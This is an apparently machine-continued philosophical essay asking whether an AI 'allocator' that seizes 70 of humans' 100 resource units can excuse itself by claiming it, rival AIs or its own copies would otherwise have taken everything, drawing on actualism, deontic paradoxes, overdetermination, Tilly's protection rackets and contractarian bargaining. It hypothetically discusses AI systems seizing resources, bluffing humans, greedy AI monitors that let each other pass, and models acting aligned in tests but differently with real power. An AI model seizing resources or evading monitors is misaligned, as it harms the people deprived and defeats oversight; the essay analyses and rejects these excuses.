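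Hieronymi thinks people can predict their own choice while making it, as does Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, though some philosophers conclude that nobody can. You can be sure that you will marry your partner and still have to decide to do it. So an allocator can be certain that it would take everything, and it can say so without being dishonest.

But being certain of an outcome is no reason for fatalism if the outcome depends on your decision. Suppose you are certain that you will get married. It would still be absurd to wait and see whether it happens, because you have to decide to do it. Now suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever you do. You should plan around that risk, even though the outcome is uncertain, because you can't change it. Taking everything is like the marriage, however sure the allocator is that it would do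 it. It would be like the illness only if nothing the allocator decided could make a difference.

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, describes a friend who has come into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only making a prediction, and that anyone who knows him would make the same one. He may be right about the odds, but he is talking as if somebody else were making the decision.

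White accepts an argument from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that explains part of the mistake. If you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason for or against getting up, because you can make the prediction false by getting up. But predictions about *later* choices can be relevant. If you know you would say something cruel to your mother on the phone, it may be best not to call her on Mother's Day, even though you could call and be kind.

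White wants to allow this kind of coping without letting people give in to their faults. He therefore proposes that people may not use their own expected wrongdoing to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better people. An allocator that expected to seize everything next year could cope by warning humans, giving up its access to the power stations, or asking engineers to change it. It would be taking advantage of its fault if it instead took 70 units now for its own projects and explained that this would keep it from wanting the rest.

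### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long debated how far an agent's future failings affect what it ought to do now. Holly Smith introduced the standard example, which is best known from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and second best if he declined, so that somebody else could write it. It would be worst if he accepted and never wrote it. He is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off.

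*Actualists* judge each option by what would actually happen if he took it, so they say he ought to decline. *Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the main objection to each view. Under possibilism, people can be obliged to take a step that will lead to disaster. Under actualism, people can escape their duties because they have bad characters. In an extreme example, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill no one else, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill the one person today.

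The allocator's position could be similar. Suppose that taking 70 units this year would satisfy it for good, but that if it took nothing this year it would take all 100 next year:

| This year | Next year | What humans keep | Would it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes nothing | takes nothing | 100 | no, though the allocator could do it |
| takes 70 | takes nothing | 30 | yes, if it takes 70 now |
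| takes nothing | takes 100 | 0 | yes, if it takes nothing now |

Under actualism, the allocator ought to take the 70, because that leaves humans 30 units instead of the 0 they would have if it waited. A less greedy allocator, which would take only 50 next year if it took nothing now, ought to wait, because waiting would leave humans 50 units instead of 30. Under actualism, then, the greedier allocator may take more this year because it would behave worse next year.

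Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism is less favorable to the allocator. They think the verdict depends on which options we compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes them distinguishing how to evaluate options from how to select which options to evaluate. If we compare whole courses of action, Procrastinate ought to accept and write. If we compare only accepting with declining, he ought to decline. These duties conflict, but he can still avoid breaking any. If he did accept and write, accepting would have led to a review, so he would have had no duty to decline. Likewise, the allocator ought to leave humans alone in both years, and if it did, it would have no duty to take 70 units first.

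Someone can get a convenient verdict by leaving an option out. In the encyclopedia's example, a man could go to work, gamble at home, or kill someone at home, and if he didn't gamble, he would kill. So if the only options are gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. The defence of the allocator has the same structure. It compares leaving 30 units with not leaving 30 units, which would have meant leaving none. Once we list leaving 100 as a separate option, leaving 30 is no longer the best.

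### What is still under the agent's control

Some philosophers take a position between actualism and possibilism, often called securitism. They treat an agent's future conduct as fixed only if the agent can't change it now.

Another of Smith's cases shows why it matters what we hold fixed. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She ought to stay in her lane at her present speed, but she is changing lanes without accelerating. If we treat the lane change as fixed, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. If we treat her speed as fixed, she should stay in her lane. A driver who followed both pieces of advice would stay in her lane, accelerate, and hit the truck. Smith concludes that we shouldn't hold fixed what someone is freely doing at the moment we are assessing.

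That rules out the allocator's argument in its basic form, where taking 70 units and taking all 100 are options at the same moment. The allocator can't defend taking 70 by treating its willingness to take 100 as settled, because it is still deciding how much to take and could take nothing.

When the worse act would come later, securitists ask whether the agent could prevent it by what it decides now. Suppose Procrastinate would fail to write the review only because he would accept the invitation without intending to write it. Securitists say he should accept, because he could sincerely decide to write the review and would then do so. If nothing he could decide today would get the review written, they say he should decline.

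An AI system may have more ways than a professor to control its later conduct. It could hand over its passwords, delete its access to the machinery, or let someone retrain it. If any of these steps would stop it from seizing everything next year, it ought to take that step and leave humans their 100 units. Securitism leads to the same conclusion as actualism, that the system should take the 70, only if no such step would work. Even then, securitism gives it no reason to keep the 70 if it could put them somewhere safe for humans to use.

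Travis Timmerman, who defends a hybrid view with Yishai Cohen, distinguishes a practical "ought" from a moral one. The practical "ought" takes an agent's faults into account, so in this sense an agent sometimes ought to do something morally wrong now to keep itself from doing something worse later. On this view someone could rightly advise the murderer to kill one person rather than ten without having to call the killing permissible.

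### If you take, take less

There are duties that apply only to people who are already breaking another duty. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, we need them because it matters how people behave once things have gone wrong. But they are surprisingly hard to fit into a formal logic of obligation. James Forrester showed this in 1984 with the paradox of gentle murder, which Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out in roughly these steps:

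1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 6 contradicts line 1, yet each step looks reasonable. The last step relies on a rule of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The rule is that if p implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), where O(p) means "p ought to be the case".

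The same steps would turn advice to an allocator into permission to take humans' resources. The advice is that if the allocator takes humans' resources, it ought to take 70 units rather than 100. It does take them, so it ought to take 70. Taking 70 units is taking humans' resources, so it ought to take humans' resources, and therefore it may take them.

Philosophers disagree about which step fails. Forrester suspected the rule behind the last step. Jackson and Pargetter have to reject that rule anyway, because they think Procrastinate ought to accept and write but deny that he ought to accept. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the paradox rests on a mistake about what the "ought" applies to. On this kind of reading, Smith ought to be gentle in murdering Jones, but it doesn't follow that he ought to murder him. Joaquin thinks that "ought" properly applies to instructions, such as "be gentle",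 rather than to descriptions of what people do, and that the paradox disappears once we observe this distinction. No solution has won general agreement, but all are attempts to avoid line 6, since nobody thinks that Smith acquires a duty to murder Jones by murdering him.

"If you take, take less" can therefore be good advice without implying "you may take". Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation offers a way to give the allocator some credit for following it. Someone who could take nothing, 70 units or 100 has a primary duty to take nothing. If he isn't going to do that, he has a secondary duty to take only 70. An allocator that takes 70 breaks one duty, and an allocator that takes 100 breaks two. (This is different from the flood, where the larger loss would have been permissible.)

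### When training produced the disposition

An AI system's dispositions come largely from its training, which people designed. Suppose a system tells humans, "If I hadn't agreed to leave you 30 units, I would have taken everything." This could mean several things, and which one is right affects how much we should blame the system.

The system might be describing a defect. Perhaps it has studied its past behaviour and found that it seizes resources in certain situations whatever it has resolved to do. Its statement would then be like a patient's report of a genetic condition, and its situation would resemble that of the man turning into the Hulk in Hanna's example. We would have much less reason to blame it for taking resources if it couldn't stop itself, and more reason to blame the people who trained it and put it in charge of the power stations. But it would still be to blame for what it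 could control, such as failing to warn anyone once it knew about the defect, or keeping the power stations when it could have given them up.

The system might instead be announcing a decision to take everything if humans refuse its terms. It would then be in the kidnapper's position. Even if it calls this decision a prediction, it could decide differently, and humans can ask it to justify its choice.

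A policy that the system could revise falls between these. Training might have left the system strongly inclined to acquire resources, but still able to recognise and act on reasons not to. Many human vices are like this. The philosopher Jacob Ross describes Sally, a good woman whom Satanists will kidnap and corrupt. She will then be disposed to kill, but still able to refrain, and Ross concludes that she ought to kill no one. The corruption wouldn't be her fault, which may be a reason to blame her less, but it wouldn't make killing permissible. The same goes for a system that could resist what its training inclined it to do.

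A system of this kind might object that humans made it greedy. That argument has some force against the developers who trained it, if they knew what they were doing, but it is a poor answer to the billions of people who had no part in the training and lost 70 percent of what they had.

Humans may find it hard to tell which kind of statement a system is making. One useful sign is how it responds to offers of restraint. A system that regretted a defect would have reason to welcome a lock on the power stations, as the smoker welcomes the tax. If it refused the lock and kept citing the defect, it would look more like the friend at the racetrack. Humans could also check whether its behaviour changed when they gave it reasons or altered its training. These signs aren't conclusive, since a capable system could accept a lock it knew how to open.

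The statement could also be false. Cohen mentions well-paid people who say they would work less if taxes rose, but like their jobs so much that they would carry on as before. An allocator has a similar motive to bluff, because a share of 30 units looks more generous if people are convinced that the allocator would otherwise have taken everything.

Still, humans can decide what to do without settling how much to blame the system. If they have good evidence that it will take everything unless they accept 30 units, they may have to treat its intention as a fact, as the parents do with the kidnapper's. Accepting can be sensible even if the system has no excuse. Cohen says that the poor can take the intentions of the rich as given, though the rich cannot treat their own choices as "objective data".

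Humans might even urge the allocator to take 70 units rather than everything. Some actualists argue that Procrastinate ought to decline because a friend ought to advise him to. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman reply that the best advice to give may be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, you should tell him to turn left. Likewise, humans who tell the allocator to take 70 needn't believe that it ought to.

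Humans can also plan around the system's disposition without giving in to it. They can refuse to let the system run anything else, move what they still have out of its reach, or retrain it if they get the chance. If the system asks people to treat its greed as a fixed fact, it has little basis for objecting when they take precautions against it.

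## What if other AI systems would have taken everything?

The argument is most favourable to the allocator when another AI system would have taken everything. An allocator can't excuse taking 70 units by saying that it would otherwise have taken 100 itself, because it could have decided to take none. But it usually can't decide what another system does, so here it is more like the friend who tells the parents that the kidnapper won't release their child without a ransom. Like the surgeon, it can point to a danger that came from outside.

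### Why competition might leave humans with nothing

Suppose two kinds of AI system start out equally large. Generous systems leave humans 30 of every 100 units they control, and greedy ones leave nothing. If each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps, the ratio of the greedy systems' size to the generous systems' size grows by a factor of 100/70 in every round. After ten rounds, the greedy systems are about 35 times as large as the generous ones.

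Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses a model of this kind, in which monitors can punish greedy systems. Write q for the chance that monitors catch a greedy system, σ for the fraction of its resources they then remove, and x for the share that generous systems leave to humans. Greedy systems spread whenever

σq < x.

If x is 0.3 and the monitors catch half of the greedy systems, they have to remove at least 60 percent of what the caught systems hold. Stopping greedy systems is harder still if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, because greedy monitors don't catch anyone. Suppose honest monitors would catch half of the greedy systems and remove 80 percent of their resources, an expected penalty of 40 percent. Once more than a quarter of all systems are greedy, the expected penalty drops below 30 percent and the greedy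 systems take over.

But the threat shrinks if humans need few resources. If they need only 30 units out of 10,000, a greedy system gains about 0.3 percent per round by taking those too, and an expected penalty of 0.3 percent is enough to stop it. In the long run the gain might be far smaller, since Redwood Research estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. Redwood makes an exception for an industrial race between systems that can't coordinate, where any one of them would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by sparing humans. As a group, the systems might lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but one that waited alone could lose much of its share to the others.

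Rival AI systems can leave humans better off. In Thompson's model, humans can move to a rival that takes less. But Mohseni finds that competition for human partners raises the human share only while AI systems still need humans.

### A protector and a competitor

Suppose that the threat is real, and a rival is about to seize all 100 of the humans' units. An allocator steps in, takes 70 units and leaves humans 30. It might be either of these:

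- A *protector* spends the 70 units on defences, which really do cost that much. Without the rival, it would have left humans alone.
- A *competitor* wants the 70 units for its own expansion and gets to them before the rival does. Without the rival, it would have taken them anyway.

Both can truthfully say that humans would otherwise have had nothing. The protector has a good justification, much like the surgeon's. It should ask humans first if there is time, as surgeons do, since some people might prefer to accept the risk. But if the defences were necessary and none that used fewer resources would have worked, the argument succeeds.

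The competitor's case looks just as good if we only ask what would have happened without its intervention, because humans gained 30 units by that comparison too. To see the difference, we have to ask what would have happened with neither the intervention nor the rival.

### When either system would have been enough

Whichever system acts first can excuse what it takes by pointing out that the other would have taken most of the humans' resources anyway.

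Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it, as with the two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot at the same man. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that we ask what such people do *together*. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, state a version of this idea, on which a group of acts harms someone if and only if:

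1. The person would have been better off if none of the acts had occurred.
2. No smaller set of acts within the group also meets condition 1.

The second condition keeps out irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing during the shooting.

The rival never carried out its seizure, so we can't include that in the group. But it did prepare to seize everything, and we can consider those preparations together with the allocator's taking of 70 units. Humans actually keep 30 units. The table shows what they would have kept otherwise:

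| What we imagine away | If the allocator is a protector | If the allocator is a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The allocator's taking | 0 | 0 |
| The rival's preparations | 100 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

If the system is a competitor, humans would have been better off only if neither act had occurred, so the two systems harmed them together. If it is a protector, removing the rival's preparations would have been enough to make humans better off, so the rival harmed them by itself and the protector isn't part of the group that did. Most people would probably say the same about the two cases.

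Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, objects that Parfit's test uses the wrong comparison. In his example, two reviewers reject a paper at a journal where one rejection is enough to block publication. If they had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, and the author would have been no better off. So the pair of rejections made no difference, and neither did each rejection on its own. Petersson concludes that anyone who thinks harm must make a difference should call the pair harmless too. The objection seems right about what would have happened, but humans can reply that their complaint is about what the two systems did, and that neither had to do it.

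Carlson and colleagues also reject the group approach. They show that Neil Feit's more elaborate version implies that the same acts can both harm and benefit someone overall. Suppose a man takes two painkillers when one would have cured his headache, and the second gives him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one pill, so by Feit's rule the two together harm him. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so they also benefit him. The simpler test above avoids this contradiction, but it still implies that neither gunman individually harmed their victim, though it is more natural to say that each did.

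Even if the two systems harmed humans together, we need to know what each is responsible for. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, complained that Parfit assumed there was an easy way to work this out from the group's total effects. Parfit soon gave up the appeal to groups. In the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he still holds that the gunmen together acted wrongly, but says that neither man's own act was wrong if judged only by its actual consequences. Whether to blame them depends on what each intended and had reason to believe. If each meant to kill the victim without knowing about the other, both are as guilty as any murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would shoot. *Overdetermination and Obligation* likewise argues that people's intentions decide whether they act wrongly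 in such cases.

By this standard, we can criticise the competitor without showing that it made humans worse off, because it set out to take 70 units whether or not anyone else would have taken them.

### Many small contributions

A race might involve dozens of systems, none of which could ruin humans alone. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland describe a man, Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel garden waste into the lake, which rises and drowns him. Suppose forty loads would have been enough. Tom, one of the fifty-one, knows that Robinson will drown whatever Tom does. Similarly, fifty-one AI systems might each buy up farmland, when purchases by forty would be enough to leave humans without food.

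Barry and Øverland think Tom has a reason to stop, though a sceptic would say he has none. They think the strength of that reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be one of the people who bring it about. If the loads go in one after another, the first forty drown Robinson and the last eleven have no effect. Someone who doesn't know his place in the order has a 40 in 51 chance, or about 78 percent, of helping to kill Robinson.

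They also point out that if there were still time to save Robinson, it would seem fair to make the fifty-one contribute much more to the rescue than an innocent bystander. The sceptic finds this hard to explain. Humans who need protection from a race could likewise ask the systems in it to contribute, including any that can show their own withdrawal would have changed nothing.

### Copies of one model

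Suppose a thousand copies of one AI model manage farms around the world, and each seizes the farm it manages. One of them says that if it had refused, another copy would have taken the farm.

Petersson's objection to group harm doesn't help this copy, because it applies only to agents who would have acted independently. He contrasts them with accomplices in a murder, where it is often reasonable to think that neither would have acted without the other. Copies are more like accomplices, even if they never communicate, because they have the same training. If this one had been disposed to refuse, the others probably would have been too. The excuse works only if we imagine one copy malfunctioning while the rest carry on as before. A supermarket chain couldn't excuse one branch for cheating its customers by saying that the next branch would have cheated them.

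Suppose that if this copy had refused, there was an 80 percent chance that the other copies would have refused too and a 20 percent chance that they would have taken all 100 units. Humans would then have kept 80 units on average. Leaving them 30 is a loss of 50, although it would be a gain of 30 if the other copies were certain to take everything.

Copies can diverge because they may have different instructions and information, and a company that retrains its copy could change its dispositions considerably. After enough retraining, two descendants of one model might be no more alike than two unrelated systems. Humans could test many copies in the same situation to see whether they refuse together. Until someone does, an allocator that blames its own copies hasn't shown that the danger came from outside.

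### When the allocator raised the risk

An allocator can also be responsible for part of a danger. Suppose humans would have faced a 10 percent chance of losing all 100 units if the allocator had stayed out of a race for resources. It joins the race, which raises the chance to 90 percent, and then guarantees humans 30 units.

| Baseline | Chance of losing everything | Units humans could expect | Effect of a guaranteed 30 |
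|---|---|---|---|
| The raised risk | 90% | 10 | gain of 20 |
| The original risk | 10% | 90 | loss of 60 |

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The gain of 20 is the effect of the guarantee alone, once the race is under way. The loss of 60 also includes the effect of the allocator joining the race, which lowered humans' expected units by 80, while the guarantee raised them by 20. We need the second figure to judge whether humans are better off because of the allocator, though the allocator's defender will quote the first.

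Expected units may not be the best measure, since a guarantee is worth something to people who dislike risk. Suppose that well-being is the square root of the number of units, so that 100 units give 10 points and each extra unit adds less than the last. The guaranteed 30 units are then worth about 5.5 points, compared with 1 point under the raised risk and 9 under the original risk. The allocator would have to guarantee 81 units to make up for the race.

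The allocator has a stronger case if survival matters far more than anything else and 30 units are enough to survive on. Humans then have a reason to prefer a certain 30 units to a 90 percent chance of 100, so the allocator has made them better off even by the original baseline. It would still have to explain why it couldn't protect them while keeping fewer units for itself, since it kept 70 and the original danger reduced humans' expected share by only 10.

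### When rivals respond to one another

In that example, we assumed that the allocator raised the risk by 80 percentage points. In a real race, the allocator's contribution would be hard to separate from everyone else's.

Suppose that the allocator and one rival are both racing, that the risk is now 90 percent, and that it would be 10 percent if neither raced. To remove the allocator's contribution, we might ask what the risk would be if only the rival raced. The answer depends on how the two combine:

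| | Risk if only the rival races | Allocator's contribution | Effect of a guaranteed 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One racer is enough to cause the danger | 90% | 0 points | gain of 20 |
| It takes two racers | 10% | 80 points | loss of 60 |

If one racer is enough to add the 80 points of risk, the same test applied to the rival implies that neither system contributed anything, which leaves the 80 points unaccounted for. If it takes two, each contributed all 80, for a total of 160. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging each system's contribution over the orders in which the two could have joined. It assigns each of them 40 points in both cases. The allocator's baseline would then be a 50 percent risk, or 50 expected units, making the guaranteed 30 a loss of 20. This may be a fair way to divide a bill for damages, but it doesn't establish what would have happened, because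 humans wouldn't have faced a 50 percent risk in either case.

The table also holds the rival's behaviour fixed. If the rival raced only because it saw the allocator racing, neither would have raced without the allocator, and the risk would have been 10 percent. The allocator's contribution is then 80 percentage points, even if one racer is enough to produce the full risk. The rival might say the same about the allocator, and each may in fact have started because it expected the other to.

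*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes competition between the United States and China in similar terms, as a possible security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to become safer make the other feel threatened. In 2024 a US government commission recommended a crash programme to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Yet the paper finds that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking a race. If an American programme led China to start its own, the claim that "China would have built it anyway" might look true afterwards because of what the United States did. That would be a self-made counterfactual too, even though it describes China's choices.

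A better baseline is how the allocator's rivals would have behaved if it had never raced, starting from before it began to influence them. Estimating that takes a lot of guesswork. It would also help to know whether the allocator tried to reach an agreement with its rivals. Parfit notes that two agents can each make the best choice given what the other does, and still do worse together than they could have. If the systems could have agreed to leave humans their 100 units, neither can treat the other's plans as fixed.

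### Developers who warn about what they build

AI companies are in a similar position when they say that powerful AI is dangerous but that a less careful company will build it if they don't. In September 2026 a former employee of the AI company Anthropic published a post explaining why he had resigned. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The magazine Current Affairs responded to such warnings with *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (2026).

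A developer could reply that, as with Tom at the lake, its stopping would change nothing. This might be true of a small company that copies others, but it is harder to believe of a leading one, whose results show rivals what is possible and attract investors to the whole industry. A careful developer may still reduce the overall danger, for instance by discovering safety methods that everyone adopts. To show that it has, it must compare the present with a world in which it never joined the race, not just one in which it drops out now and its rivals continue.

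If a system seizes resources after its developers trained it recklessly, both may be fully to blame. One's responsibility doesn't have to reduce the other's, so neither can clear itself just by showing that the other is at fault. A developer also can't treat its own system as one of the "others" who would have taken everything.

Some critics suspect that the warnings are self-serving. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how it is governed. Neither point shows that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from a real danger. But a company that does so shouldn't be the main judge of how serious the danger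 is, or of what others should give up for protection from it.

### Protection rackets

In a protection racket, a gangster charges shopkeepers for protection from damage that he would otherwise do himself. The historian and sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares European states to such rackets. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for reducing it. A legitimate protector provides protection that people need against a danger he has little control over, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. Tilly argues that governments often fail this test because many of the threats they protect people from are imaginary or result from their own activities. He offers this as an analogy and admits that he gives little evidence for it, so it doesn't settle how any particular state arose, but the definition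 is still useful.

The allocator that raised the risk from 10 percent to 90 percent and then charged 70 units for safety is only mostly a racketeer, because a 10 percent risk existed before it acted. This mixture of extortion and real protection isn't unusual. Tilly remarks that a mobster may really be a brothel's best protection against the police.

Tilly judges the price of protection with a calculation by the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes to protect his subjects and keep them in line, but spends only 50 million on doing so, the other 25 million is *tribute*, a profit he can make because he controls the means of violence. By the same calculation, an allocator that takes 70 units and spends 20 on defence collects 50 in tribute.

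A protector that reports low tribute isn't necessarily honest, because it can inflate its costs. Lane expected governments owned by their citizens to keep both costs and tribute low. He thought managers who owned the government would keep costs high by raising their own wages. An AI system that answers to nobody is in the same position as those managers. It could list new data centres and factories as defence spending and report that it makes no profit from protection.

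Comparing prices is also impossible if nobody else offers protection. Lane thought that violence tends towards monopoly because it is cheaper to produce on a large scale, so an allocator might become the only protector without doing anything wrong. But if the allocator disabled the alternatives, including humans' own defences, it would be more like the trader who secretly bought up all the penicillin.

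### What would tell a protector from a racketeer

The best place to start is probably the history of the threat. If rivals were already seizing human resources in places the allocator had never influenced, the danger probably didn't come from the allocator. There is more reason to suspect the allocator if the rivals began to arm only after it did, or if they use its technology, follow its orders, or are copies of it. Investigators would need records that the allocator couldn't alter, such as logs kept by chip suppliers and power companies.

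They could then look at what happened to the 70 units. Defences against a rival should be where the rival is likely to attack, and the amount of resources they use should depend partly on its strength. Probes sent to distant stars, for example, don't protect anyone's farm. An allocator acting as a protector would also have reasons to welcome solutions that use fewer resources, such as a treaty with the rival or weapons that humans control themselves, whereas a racketeer would lose income from them. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population of AI systems that they monitor. An allocator that accepted such monitors would be easier to believe, if it couldn't deceive them.

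Developers can look for warning signs before a system controls anything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes test questions in which a model learns that other AI systems are gaining more resources and influence than it has, or that it has become more capable than they are. One answer counted as aligned is to request only the resources its current tasks require and to tell human overseers about its new abilities. A bad score would be more informative than a good one, which is weak evidence because a model can choose that answer in a test and act differently when it has real power.

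The clearest evidence might come after the danger has passed. If the rival collapsed and defence required only 5 units a year instead of 70, a protector would return the other 65, or at least stop collecting them, while a racketeer would keep collecting 70 and probably announce a new threat.

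## Should bargaining power decide what counts as a gain?

A shopkeeper who pays a racketeer is better off than if she had refused and he had burned down her shop, but worse off than if he had never come. Most of us would say she lost money to him. But some political philosophers give more weight to the first comparison, and an allocator could use their reasoning to argue that 30 units are a real gain for humans.

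These philosophers are contractarians, who think justice consists of terms that self-interested people would all accept because everyone does better under them than with no agreement. They therefore have to decide what would happen without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a social contract theory begins by describing an initial situation, which in bargaining theory is the "no agreement position". That position might include only what people could get by keeping to themselves, or also what others would do to them.

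### The case for starting from power

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that where there is no government, a captive who promises a ransom for his life is obliged to pay it. Hobbes saw this as an exchange that benefits both sides, since the captive gets his life and the captor gets money. An allocator that lets humans keep 30 units if they give up the rest could describe its terms the same way.

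Hobbes thought people were roughly equal in power, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Everyone therefore had a reason to want peace. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a case without that equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to resist us, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own no property. In his view, we have rules of property because they are useful to everyone who follows them, and we would gain nothing by following them with these creatures.

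If AI systems become powerful enough, humans might be in the position of Hume's creatures. By his reasoning, humans could then call the loss of 70 units cruel, but not unjust. Hume also remarked that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to them, and to drop the restraints of justice and even of humanity. So a stronger side may be too quick to conclude that the weaker one has no claims.

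The economist James Buchanan developed the most systematic version of this approach in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He wrote that "we start from here, from where we are", and not from an idealised world (quoted by Econlib). *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) describes Buchanan's simplest case. Two people each receive a fixed amount of the only scarce good, which falls from the sky. Each can spend effort taking some of the other's portion and defending their own. Buchanan calls the stable result the *natural distribution*. Both could do better by agreeing to stop fighting, and they bargain over the savings.

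Suppose that 100 units a year fall on humans and 100 on an AI system. Humans spend 20 on defence, while the system spends 20 on raiding and captures 50:

| | Humans | AI system | Wasted on fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What falls on each | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Natural distribution | 30 | 130 | 40 |
| Peace, with the savings split equally | 50 | 150 | 0 |

Humans gain 20 units from peace, although they have to hand over half of what falls on them every year. Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, points to a passage where Buchanan accepts something like this. Buchanan wrote that when people are unequal in the natural equilibrium, they may be unable to agree on who owns what until one side has transferred goods to the other.

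This approach has advantages. An article on Econlib explains that Buchanan's contract needs only unanimous agreement, not natural law, and that he does not assume people bargain as equals. Humans and an AI system might never agree about rights, but they could still agree that both would rather stop fighting. Starting from power also helps explain which agreements last. A self-interested system that could get 130 units by raiding won't keep a treaty that gives it 100.

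### Rewarding the ability to do damage

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a principle of justice. One of his examples came from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide the evenings between two neighbours separated by a thin wall. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Luke suffers more than Matthew when they play at the same time, so Matthew has the stronger threat. Braithwaite gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls pointed out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke was playing, the same method would let him drum whenever he liked. Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong, and that a fair division needs a starting point that is itself morally acceptable.

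As with the drummer, the less an allocator would lose by fighting humans, the more it can demand for keeping the peace.

A follower of Buchanan might reply that the theory was meant only to identify what people could agree to, not what is fair. That is a reasonable aim, but "humans gained 30 units" then means only that humans prefer 30 units to the war, and they can prefer it while still objecting to having to choose.

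The philosopher David Gauthier tried to exclude threats while still basing morality on self-interest. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's natural distribution and the *threat point*, which is what would happen if both sides carried out their most effective threats. He tells a story about masters who keep slaves at work with guards and whips. This is expensive for the masters and miserable for the slaves, so one master proposes that the masters stop using force and the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Everyone would be better off. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves see no reason to serve, and they stop.

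Gauthier concludes that it isn't rational to keep an agreement whose terms merely preserve the results of coercion, and he says the same about Buchanan's two people. According to Torek, Gauthier thinks the threat to go back to fighting is unreal because fighting would benefit nobody. He also thinks that rewarding a former predator encourages others to prey on people before they bargain.

Whether the threat is real depends on how strong the predator is. In the example above, suppose that humans disarm and then stop handing over the 50 units. The AI system gets 100 units a year if it leaves them alone and at least 130 if it goes back to raiding, so it would raid, and humans would be foolish to ignore the threat. Gauthier's argument works better against a raider that would get less than 100 by raiding, perhaps because humans would raid it in return. The masters gave up their means of coercion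 when they dismissed their guards, but an AI system that could rebuild its weapons overnight would still be able to carry out its threat after disarming.

### What each side would have if the other were absent

Gauthier replaces the threat point with a rule he calls the *proviso*, adapted from John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under the proviso, nobody may improve their own situation through an interaction that worsens someone else's, unless they have to do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. To decide whether I have made you worse off, we compare your situation with the no-interaction baseline, which is what you could have expected in my absence.

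The masters clearly break this rule, since they live off the slaves' work and the slaves would be better off without them. The allocator seems to break it too. Humans would have 100 units without the allocator, which takes 70 of them for its own projects.

But an allocator breaks the proviso only if it benefits from humans as well as making them worse off. In one of Gauthier's examples, someone who lives upstream dumps waste in a river and ruins the water for the people below. If this is their only interaction, the polluter doesn't break the proviso, because he would be just as well off with nobody downstream. An AI system whose factories overheated the planet could make the same excuse, because it would have built the same factories if there were no humans.

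Torek shows that the gap is wider than this. Imagine that some of the good in Buchanan's world bounces off your head and I take it. If you hadn't been there, it would have landed on the ground and I would have found it anyway. Taking it therefore leaves me no better off than I would have been without you, so the proviso allows it. Torek applies the same reasoning to farmland. If you farm the best land and I have to farm worse land, the proviso lets me take enough of your crop to make up the difference, because I could have used the better land if you hadn't existed.

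An AI system could reason this way about nearly everything humans found rather than made. Without humans, it could have had all the land, sunlight and minerals. The proviso might protect our machines and the part of a harvest that comes from our work, but not the land under them.

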